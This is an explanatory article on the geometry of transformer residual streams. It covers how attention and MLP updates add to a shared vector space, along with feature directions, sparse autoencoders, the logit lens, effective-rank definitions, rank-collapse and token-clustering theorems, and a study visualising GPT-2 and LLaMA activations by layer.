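# Geometry of the residual stream: how attention and MLP layers shape features across a transformer's depth

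## How a transformer adds to one shared vector space

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each piece of the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. It uses the final version to predict the next word. Researchers call this changing vector the residual stream. Its geometry means how long these vectors are, what angles they form, how many dimensions they fill, and which directions correspond to properties of the text such as tense or sentiment.

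Attention layers and MLP layers both add their results to the same vectors, so each layer's contribution mixes with those of all the others. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, studies how each kind of layer shapes the properties stored in these vectors and what happens to a property between the first layer and the last. The answers depend a good deal on the measurement method, but every method starts from the same few equations.

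### From text to prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a learned vector from an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the example used in *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each vector has 1,600 numbers.

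The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector, specific to the token's position, to each embedding. Meta's LLaMA models instead rotate certain vectors inside the attention layers by an angle that depends on position. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) explains that this difference affects the geometry, because of the two, only GPT-2's stream carries an explicit position vector from the start.

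The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (48 in the largest GPT-2). Each block is an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, and each of these layers is called a sublayer. After the last block, the model rescales each vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, also called the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

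An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. At each position a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $i$ and at every earlier position, and softmax converts these products into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix:

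$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ places on position $j$, $W_V$ produces the values and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The layer's result is the sum over its heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the weights $A$ determine which positions the information comes from, while $W_O W_V$ separately determines what the head takes from them and in what form it arrives.

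The MLP has a different shape:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector into a larger space, typically with four times as many dimensions, whose coordinates are the MLP's neurons. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original dimension. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, a column of $W_2$, and the MLP's output is a weighted sum of these columns plus a constant vector.

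Attention moves information between positions, while an MLP, whose formula includes only one position, works on each position separately, using what is already there. This follows from the equations alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also describes MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts, which is a looser generalisation from experiments.

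### Two additions per block

Let $h$ be the vector at some position as it enters a block. The block changes it in two steps:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

$$h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h'))$$

The notation omits the vectors at earlier positions, which the attention layer also uses. A sublayer's update is the vector it adds to the stream. Ning and colleagues call a sublayer's output before the addition "pre-add" and the stream after the addition "post-add". The distinction matters when someone plots or measures "the activations of a layer", because the two can look nothing alike.

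Now unroll the equations. Let $h_0$ be the embedding, with the position vector included where the model has one, and let $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ be the attention and MLP updates of block $\ell$. After the first block the stream is $h_0 + a_1 + m_1$. The second block takes this sum and adds two more terms, which gives $h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2$. After $L$ blocks:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

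In the largest GPT-2 model, the final state at each position is the sum of one embedding and 96 updates, each a vector of 1,600 numbers.

The sum is exact, but it only records additions. Every update is a nonlinear function of the stream at that point, so if a researcher deletes $a_3$, most of the later terms change too. (Whether "linear" is a good word for such a stream is in dispute.)

The result also depends on where the normalisation sits. Layer norm, one form of normalisation, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and offset to each coordinate. The equations above describe the pre-norm design, which GPT-2 and LLaMA share. In this design, each sublayer normalises its own copy of the stream, and the normalisation leaves the stream itself unchanged. The original transformer of 2017 used a post-norm design,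 which normalises after the addition, so each step rescales everything accumulated so far and the plain sum no longer holds. The two designs are easy to confuse. *Patterns and Messages*, an introductory post by McCormick, describes the norms as interrupting the stream, which fits post-norm models. In a pre-norm model, only the final normalisation, just before the output matrix, interrupts the stream.

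Many papers leave normalisation out of their equations. Elhage and colleagues justify this by noting that everything in layer norm except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the matrices that come next. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number. For a given input, then, apart from those fixed adjustments, normalisation changes the length of the vector a sublayer receives but not its direction. However, the number differs across layers and tokens, which Elhage and colleagues concede makes it hard to compare the importance of paths that run through different layers.

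### The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel through which all the layers interact. Because the stream is a sum of many contributions, they prefer to trace how each contribution connects to the output rather than treat the stream as the fundamental object of study. They say a sublayer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input matrices, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. The stream does no processing itself, but it is the only route by which a layer can affect another layer at the same position or affect the prediction.

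A residual is normally what remains after a subtraction, and McCormick says he misread the term for a long time. The term fits because each sublayer learns the difference between the old vector and the new one, which the network then adds to the old vector.

A layer's update stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, so a late layer can use what an early layer wrote without the layers in between passing it on. Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix to get "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Two layers can also avoid interacting entirely by using different subspaces (sets of directions). This is especially easy for attention heads, since a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions.

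Nothing in the architecture makes an individual coordinate of the stream meaningful by itself. Setting normalisation aside, as above, the model would behave the same if one rotated the whole space and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. The meaningful quantities in the stream are lengths, angles and subspaces, which rotation preserves. MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

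Space in the stream is also scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components therefore specialise in clearing space. They found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, as expected if a neuron detects something and then subtracts it. Some attention heads showed a similar pattern. They called these observations hints, which is appropriate because such weights might erase information only under particular conditions. Their detailed analysis covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The equations also apply to large models, but the claims about how large models use the stream need separate evidence.

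### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that a noun is plural, say, or that a passage is in French. The common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

in which $\phi_i$ is a vector of length one for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's strength on this input. To estimate the strength one takes the dot product of $h$ and $\phi_i$; to strengthen the feature artificially one adds more of $\phi_i$. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen".

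Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak form, in which some are. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour in the expected way, which supports the weak form. Features that occupy several dimensions or lie along curves are evidence against the strong form. A direction that changes behaviour as expected may also be only one of the ways a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

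The standard way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.025.

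Superposition is possible because a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. This causes some interference, because a strong feature shows up faintly when other features are read, but the interference stays small as long as only a few features are active at a time. The hypothesis would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated concepts. It is not established, however, and Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

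If superposition holds, the feature directions are not visible in the coordinates, and researchers have to search for them. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. An encoder computes a list of strengths $z$, most of which are zero, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation, $\hat h = W_d z + b_d$. Training in the standard version minimises

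$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. Each column of $W_d$ is a decoder direction, the vector that one SAE feature contributes to the reconstruction.

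SAE features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but they depend partly on how the SAE was trained. Two training runs with different random starts can yield different dictionaries, and a general feature can fail to fire where a more specific one has absorbed its direction. An SAE also normally describes only one location in the network. Entry 512 in one layer's dictionary need not correspond to entry 512 in the next layer's, so any claim that "the same feature" persists across layers requires a method for matching features between dictionaries.

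### PCA and the logit lens

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a cloud of activations without needing to know what the features are. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture of the cloud. Ning and colleagues, who apply PCA to activations from six points in each block, note that its main weakness is that it treats variance as a sign of meaningful structure. Activations can vary little along a direction that still matters a great deal to the prediction. Analysts normally subtract the average activation before applying PCA, but Ning and colleagues skip this step to avoid shifting the origin of the space.

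The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist, applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to the state after an intermediate block, as if the network ended there, to show which tokens score highest. In GPT-2, the guesses from early layers were often nonsense or shallow, and they improved gradually with depth. After the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones.

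The logit lens could have failed, because a network can perform the same computation while rotating the space at every layer, and the output matrix would then not give meaningful predictions from intermediate states. Nostalgebraist explained its success by arguing that the additive design makes it easy to leave the space as it is, and that ordinary training favours many small changes over a few large ones. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes part of the trouble to drift in how features are represented from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this drift with a separate learned transformation at each layer. Because it is trained to match the final output, it can make an intermediate state look closer to the final prediction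 than it is. Both lenses show what can be decoded from a state, but later layers may not use that information.

### Effective rank

How many dimensions does a set of activations occupy? Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank counts the singular values that are not zero, which is nearly useless for real activations, because noise makes almost all of them slightly positive. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed a graded count. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_k$, compute the entropy of the shares, and take the exponential:

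$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The result ranges from 1, when all the data lie along a single direction, to the ordinary rank, reached only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Rotating the data or scaling them uniformly does not change the result, which suits a space without preferred coordinates.

Papers use the term "effective rank" for two different quantities. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) follows Roy and Vetterli's original definition and weights by the singular values of the activations. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025), which concerns weight matrices, squares the singular values first. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) cites Roy and Vetterli but uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix.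 This has the same effect as squaring, because those eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred data.

The choice can change the answer several times over. Take one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1:

| Weights | Share of the large value | Share of each small value | Entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 10/109, about 9.2% | 1/109, about 0.9% | 4.48 | about 88 |
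| Squared singular values | 100/199, about 50.3% | 1/199, about 0.5% | 2.98 | about 20 |

The ordinary rank is 100 in both rows, and both weightings are valid. Squares correspond to variance, so the lower figure reflects that half the variance lies along one direction, while the higher figure gives more weight to the many weak directions. Two papers that report 88 and 20 may therefore be describing identical data.

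Centring the activations can also change the effective rank. Suppose the large singular value in the example came entirely from an offset that all the activations share. Subtracting the average would remove it and leave the ninety-nine equal values, so the effective rank would be 99 under either weighting.

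## What the equations imply about attention and MLP updates

The update equations alone determine how far one update can turn the residual stream and where an attention head can write. With stronger assumptions, they also predict what many layers of attention do to a set of tokens, though several of those assumptions don't hold in real models.

### How far one update turns the stream

Suppose a sublayer adds an update $u$ at right angles to the stream vector $h$. This is a sensible first case, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The old vector, the update and the new vector form a right-angled triangle. Writing $r = \lVert u \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ for the ratio of lengths,

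$$\text{turn} = \arctan(r), \qquad \frac{\lVert h + u \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{1 + r^2}$$

A perpendicular update of length 2 on a stream of length 10 turns the stream by 11.3 degrees and lengthens it by 2%. The same update on a stream of length 100 turns it by 1.1 degrees and lengthens it by 0.02%. When $r$ is small, the turn in radians is about $r$ and the lengthening is about $r^2/2$, so a small perpendicular update changes almost only the stream's direction.

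Real updates usually have a part along the stream as well. Let that part be $a$ times the stream's length (negative if it points backwards) and the perpendicular part be $b$ times the stream's length. If $a > -1$, the stream turns by $\arctan(b/(1+a))$ and its length is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1+a)^2 + b^2}$. An update of length 2 that points exactly along a stream of length 10 makes the stream 20% longer without turning it.

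In a pre-norm model, an update that changes only the length of the residual vector has no effect on the next sublayer, because normalisation divides out the length. The same holds for the output matrix, so an update affects either one only if it changes the vector's direction.

Length still matters indirectly, because an update changes the direction of a longer stream less, and because earlier updates make up a smaller share of a longer stream. When the update of length 2 from the earlier example is added to the stream of length 10, it contributes a component of about 0.2 to the stream rescaled to length one. If later layers write in other directions until the stream has length 100, that component falls to 0.02. Later layers then receive the update at a tenth of its former strength, even though it is still in the sum.

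Suppose that the embedding and all 96 updates in the largest GPT-2 had the same length, and that each update was perpendicular to the stream it joined. The first update would turn the stream by 45 degrees and the last by 5.8 degrees. Actual updates vary in length. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) notes that in pre-norm models both the stream and the outputs of later sublayers get longer with depth, so the size of late turns depends on which grows faster. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied randomly initialised networks made only of MLP blocks. In these networks, each block's influence relative to the stream shrinks with depth under pre-norm and stays constant under post-norm, which resets the stream's length at every step.

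The angle measures how far the stream turned. A turn of one degree may still affect the prediction more than a turn of ten, because a later weight matrix can respond strongly to one direction and ignore another.

### Where an attention head can write

A head's output matrix $W_O$ has one column for each of the head's dimensions, so the head's output is always a combination of those columns. In the largest GPT-2, a head has 64 dimensions and the stream has 1,600, so each head can write only within a fixed subspace of at most 64 dimensions, 4% of the total. A similar limit applies to its input. The value matrix $W_V$ maps 1,600 dimensions to 64, so changes to the normalised stream within a fixed subspace of at least 1,536 dimensions don't affect the head's values.

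This limit applies to each head separately. The largest GPT-2 has 25 heads per layer, each writing to at most 64 dimensions, so together they could reach all 1,600 dimensions of the stream. How many directions a trained layer uses has to be measured. An MLP has no comparable limit, because its 6,400 neurons are more than enough to span the stream.

Attention and MLP layers also differ in what they can compute. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head only averages normalised vectors and applies a linear map to the average. An MLP neuron can detect a combination of features. For example, if two features each have strength 0 or 1, a neuron that adds them, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero is active only when both are present. This is a reason to expect MLPs to create many of the new features in the stream, but attention could create some too, because its weights depend nonlinearly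 on the stream.

### Virtual weights

The virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues come from tracing one layer's update into a later layer. Take two MLP layers, an early one numbered $j$ and a later one numbered $\ell$. The early layer adds $W_2^{(j)} z_j$ to the stream, where $z_j$ lists the activations of its neurons. The later layer divides the stream by some number $s$ during normalisation and multiplies it by $W_1^{(\ell)}$. The early layer's contribution to the later layer's neurons is then

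$$\frac{1}{s}\, W_1^{(\ell)} W_2^{(j)} z_j$$

with the fixed adjustments of layer norm folded into $W_1^{(\ell)}$. Each entry of the virtual weights, $W_1^{(\ell)} W_2^{(j)}$, is the dot product of one early neuron's output vector with one later neuron's input vector. An entry of 0.5 means that one extra unit of activation in the early neuron raises the later neuron's input by $0.5/s$.

An attention head has three such products, one each for its query, key and value matrices. The product with the value matrix describes what the head can pass on from an earlier layer, and the other two describe how that layer influences where the head attends. If all three are zero, the earlier layer has no direct effect on the head.

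Virtual weights describe only the direct route between two layers, but an early layer can also act through the layers in between. A large entry is also irrelevant if the early neuron never activates on real text. Small entries are even harder to interpret. For two MLP layers of the largest GPT-2, the virtual weight matrix has about 41 million entries but a rank of at most 1,600, so training cannot set the entries independently. Many of them are probably side effects of passing so many connections through a shared space, and some may harm the model's predictions.

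### What attention does without skip connections or MLPs

Adding a sublayer's output to its input is also called a skip connection, because it lets information bypass the sublayer. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied transformers without skip connections or MLPs, in which each attention layer replaces the vectors instead of adding to them. They proved that, under certain conditions, all the tokens' vectors rapidly become identical. This is usually called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

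To state the theorem, find the single vector that best approximates all the tokens and subtract it from each of them. Let $R$ be the matrix of what remains, which is zero when the tokens are identical. For a network of $L$ layers with $H$ heads each,

$$\lVert R_L \rVert \le c^{(3^L - 1)/2}\, \lVert R_0 \rVert^{3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4 \beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights and $d_{qk}$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. For a single layer the bound is $c \lVert R_0 \rVert^3$. If $c = 1$ and the differences between tokens start at 0.5, they are at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and $7 \times 10^{-9}$ after three. The bound shrinks only when $c \lVert R_0 \rVert^2$ is below 1, which requires small weights or tokens that are already similar. But Dong and colleagues saw collapse in experiments well outside this range.

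The proof turns on why the differences shrink as a cube. Write each token as $x_i = x + R_i$, a shared vector plus an individual remainder. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ has the form $x_i^\top W x_j$, which expands into four terms:

$$x^\top W x + R_i^\top W x + x^\top W R_j + R_i^\top W R_j$$

The first two terms do not depend on $j$, so they shift all of token $i$'s scores equally, and softmax ignores such shifts. The third term is the same for every $i$. Only the fourth can make two tokens distribute their attention differently, and it is the product of two remainders, so it is very small when the remainders are small. In that case, all tokens take almost the same average of the sequence and end up with almost the same vector. The remaining difference between their vectors comes from the slight difference in their attention (two factors of $R$) applied to the differences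 between the tokens (a third factor).

With skip connections, the network's output is a sum over paths, each of which passes through some layers and bypasses the others. One path bypasses every layer and delivers the original tokens unchanged. Dong and colleagues used this to show that infinitely many settings of the weights prevent the differences between tokens from shrinking, however deep the network is. This result is weak because one such setting makes every value matrix zero, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem. Their experiments are more persuasive. When they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran them on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens, the differences shrank quickly in all three models, both before and after training.

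MLPs enter the theorem through their Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which an MLP can stretch the distance between two inputs. This constant multiplies $c$, so a larger one weakens the bound and allows a slower collapse. But an MLP processes each token separately and gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so it can amplify existing differences between tokens but cannot recreate lost ones. In experiments, adding an MLP slowed or stopped the collapse in a toy model that traced circular arcs. The MLPs did not appear to help in the trained language models without skip connections, perhaps because their inputs were unlike those seen in training.

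Dong and colleagues also mistakenly concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, because they treated it as something that could be merged into the value matrix. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) pointed out that normalisation rescales each token by its own factor, whereas a value matrix acts on all tokens alike. They constructed networks of attention and normalisation, with no skip connections or MLPs, in which many inputs never collapse. They also proved that collapse still occurs, despite normalisation, when the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors.

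The original proof also requires every token to attend to every other, while GPT-style models use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues proved that token representations still collapse under causal attention alone. Every token keeps mixing in some of the first token, directly or through others, so the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Wu and colleagues found a milder pattern in complete, trained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, where the token representations moved into a narrow region with depth but kept full rank.

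### Clusters in idealised attention

A related line of mathematics keeps the skip connections and asks where the tokens go. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat depth as continuous time and each token as a point $x_i$ on a sphere of radius one. The points move according to

$$\dot{x}_i = P_i \Big( \sum_j A_{ij} V x_j \Big)$$

where $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights, $V$ is the value matrix and $P_i$ removes the part of the update that lies along $x_i$. Only the part that turns the token remains, as in the calculation for normalised reading.

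In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so each token moves towards the tokens it already resembles. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at one point. The proof is easiest to follow when all the tokens start in the same half of the sphere. Let $w$ be the direction at the centre of that half. Attention can only move the token furthest from $w$ inwards, because every other token is at least as close to $w$. The tokens keep getting closer together until they all coincide.

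This end state may take a very long time to reach. In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which then merged very slowly. Merging is even slower when attention concentrates more sharply on similar tokens. A real model has perhaps a hundred layers, so the phase with several clusters seems more relevant, though the paper doesn't prove in general that this phase occurs. They also ran a trained model, ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, on one Wikipedia paragraph. The tokens grew more alike over its 24 layers, and more so when they ran it for 48. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single prompt and a model unusually close to the theory.

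The tokens can end up in other shapes with other value matrices $V$. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) studied a version without normalisation and rescaled the tokens to stop them growing without limit. When $V$ is the identity, the tokens move to the corners of a polytope, a many-sided solid. When the largest eigenvalue of $V$ is unique and positive, they gather on at most three parallel planes.

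Under causal attention, it seemed that the value matrix alone might decide the outcome. The first token attends only to itself, so it settles along the direction that $V$ stretches most. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that, if the eigenvalues of $V$ are positive and all different, the later tokens almost always end up on that same line, at one end or the other. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved this with an example in two dimensions. The value matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, so the first token settles at $(1, 0)$. Place the second token at $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and choose queries and keys that give it a weight of 1/3 on the first token and 2/3 on itself. Its update is

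$$\tfrac{1}{3}(8, 0) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-6.4, 1.8) = (-1.6, 1.2)$$

which is exactly twice its own vector. The update lengthens the token without turning it, so the token stays where it is. The position is also stable, and 38% of 20,000 random starts ended away from the line. Yi also constructed a stable arrangement of three tokens at least 90 degrees apart, so attention does not have to pull tokens together.

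The proofs describe systems that differ from a language model in several ways:

| | Dong and colleagues, main theorem | Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens on a sphere | Typical language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections | None | Yes | Yes |
| MLPs | None | None | One per block |
| Normalisation | None | Every token has length one | Pre-norm, stream length free to grow |
| Weights | May differ between layers | Same in every layer | Different in every layer |
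| Heads per layer | Any number | One | Many |
| Attention | All tokens to all tokens | All tokens to all tokens | Each token to itself and earlier ones |

In a pre-norm model, the direction of the stream turns at a rate proportional to the perpendicular part of the update divided by the stream's length. The direction therefore follows an equation of the same form as the one on the sphere, but it turns more slowly as the stream grows. Clustering should then come later than in a post-norm model, and theory and experiment both suggest that it does. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates that, at random initialisation, rank collapse occurs much later with pre-norm than with post-norm. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) extends the comparison to training. In the paper's 48-layer post-norm models that collapsed, the training signal to the early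 layers faded, which would make a collapse hard to undo.

### Is the residual stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having a "deeply linear structure". John Hewitt objects to this description in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking what the stream is supposed to be linear in. The stream is a sum of updates, but if a researcher adds a vector $v$ to it halfway through the network, every later sublayer receives a different input and responds nonlinearly. The final state is therefore neither the old one plus $v$ nor the old one plus some simple function of $v$.

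Hewitt adds that a network without skip connections is linear in the same sense, because its current state is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. He concludes that the architecture alone gives no reason to trust methods such as the logit lens or steering (adding a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour), so they have to be judged by their results. He accepts that these methods sometimes work, and suggests that skip connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which they work.

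Hewitt is right about what follows for these methods, and the failures of the logit lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo support him. His comparison with networks that lack skip connections is less convincing, because the weights of zero in such a network mean that layer 10 receives nothing directly from layer 3. In a transformer it does, and for a given input we can split what layer 10 receives into exact contributions from each earlier layer, which virtual weights depend on. Hewitt also argues that an MLP's update is not linear in its neurons' activations, but his formula normalises the MLP's output. A standard pre-norm block normalises only the input, so its update is linear in those activations, apart from a constant.

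The best reply to the main objection concerns small changes. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in its input on its output. If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the update from layer $\ell$, a small vector $v$ added before two layers becomes

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1)v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v$$

Skip connections pass $v$ through unchanged, along with the later layers' responses to it. Without them, only the last term would remain. Everett expanded the same product for deep, randomly initialised MLP networks and found that the terms passing through few blocks dominate.

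How closely the result resembles $v$ depends on the size of those reactions. If no $J_\ell$ stretches a vector by more than 2% of its length, the reactions of 20 layers add up to at most 49% of the length of $v$. If the limit is 10%, they could reach almost six times its length. With pre-norm, each sublayer reacts less to a given $v$ as the stream grows, because it divides by the length of the stream. But the equations do not determine the size of the Jacobians in a trained model, and steering often adds vectors too large for this approximation to hold.

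## Visualising activations by layer and component: Ning et al. (2025)

The equations do not determine where a trained model's attention and MLP updates lie in the residual stream's vector space, so the most direct way to find out is to run text through the model, record the vectors and plot them. Ning and colleagues did this with two models and found that attention outputs and MLP outputs fall in separate regions of the plots across the middle blocks. They knew of no earlier study that had shown this. However, the separation may come only from a constant vector that each sublayer adds at every token, and the plots are not enough to tell this apart from a difference in the features that attention and MLP layers write.

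### What the study recorded

The texts came from PG-19, a collection of books from before 1919, cut to the longest input each model accepts.

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 128 of 1,024 tokens | 64 of 2,048 tokens |
| Middle blocks, counting from 0 | 2 to 8, out of 0 to 11 | 6 to 27, out of 0 to 31 |
| Vectors used in the plots | Full size | Reduced by PCA from 4,096 dimensions to 512 |

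In each block, Ning and colleagues recorded the vector after each of the two normalisations, the outputs of the attention and MLP layers before they were added to the residual stream, and the stream after each addition. In separate runs, they gave each model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. They focused on the middle blocks because the first and last blocks seem to be more specialised, though they admit that the boundaries they chose are somewhat arbitrary.

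The GPT-2 column is inconsistent because the paper names the model as GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but numbers the blocks 0 to 11. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, so the plots probably show that model, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions instead of GPT-2 Large's 1,280.

For most of the PCA plots, Ning et al. found the principal directions from all the recorded vectors but plotted only averages. Averaging over texts, for example, leaves one point for each combination of layer and position. This makes the plots readable but affects how to interpret the main finding.

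### The first position

In the middle blocks of both models, the vector at the first position of a text is far longer than those at other positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already found a few enormous coordinates at such positions. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. The special marker that LLaMA expects at the start of every text doesn't alone explain the vectors' length, because the vast majority of LLaMA's vocabulary also produced very long vectors when Ning and colleagues put ordinary tokens in the first position instead.

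This is puzzling because LLaMA adds no position vector, so nothing in a token's embedding marks it as the first. Causal attention may distinguish the first token, since it can attend only to itself and each head's output there depends on that token's value alone.

In an experiment that fits this idea, Ning and colleagues gave LLaMA the start marker followed by the letter "e" repeated many times. The vectors stayed fairly short for about 100 tokens, then gradually grew nearly as long as the one at the first position. The repeated letters all begin with the same value vector, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights. Only the start marker differs, and its share of the attention can shrink as the letters accumulate. A late "e" would then receive almost the same input from attention as it would if it were the first token, which would explain why its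 vector grows nearly as long.

Very long vectors can also dominate uncentred PCA, which weights each vector by its squared length. A vector 100 times longer than the rest counts as much as 10,000 of them. Ning and colleagues therefore left the first position out of most plots.

### Progress from layer to layer

At the other positions, the average vector length rises gradually with depth, jumps in the last block and drops after the final normalisation. Ning and colleagues scaled every vector to length one so that the long vectors of the late layers would not dominate the plots. The PCA plots of both models then show a clear progression from the first layer to the last.

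For the residual stream, we should expect this progression even if the updates are random. Take again a stream whose embedding and updates all have the same length, with each update now perpendicular to everything before it. The states after $i$ updates and after $j$ updates, with $i < j$, have cosine similarity

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \sqrt{\frac{i+1}{j+1}}$$

The cosine similarity is 0.98 between the states after 23 and 24 updates, 0.72 between those after 12 and 24, and 0.2 between the starting state and the state after 24. States closer together in the sequence are more similar, even though the updates point in unrelated directions. An orderly path is therefore weak evidence that features develop gradually.

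Real models also differ from this simple picture at the first block. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that GPT-2's vectors after the first block are nearly perpendicular to the embeddings that entered it. So the first block changes the stream's direction far more than a typical later step does in the random example.

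### The helix of position embeddings

To isolate the effect of position, Ning and colleagues averaged the post-add vectors of the middle blocks over texts and layers, which left one vector per position. They reduced these vectors to six dimensions with PCA and plotted all 15 pairs of dimensions. In GPT-2, every pair shows a clear curved pattern.

The pattern begins in the position embeddings. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted GPT-2 Small's 1,024 position vectors along their first three principal directions and found a helix. Those three directions account for about 90% of the variance. The helix is clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia examined, and weaker in GPT-2 XL. In OpenAI's versions, the first 100 or so positions stray from the helix, which suggests they partly use other directions.

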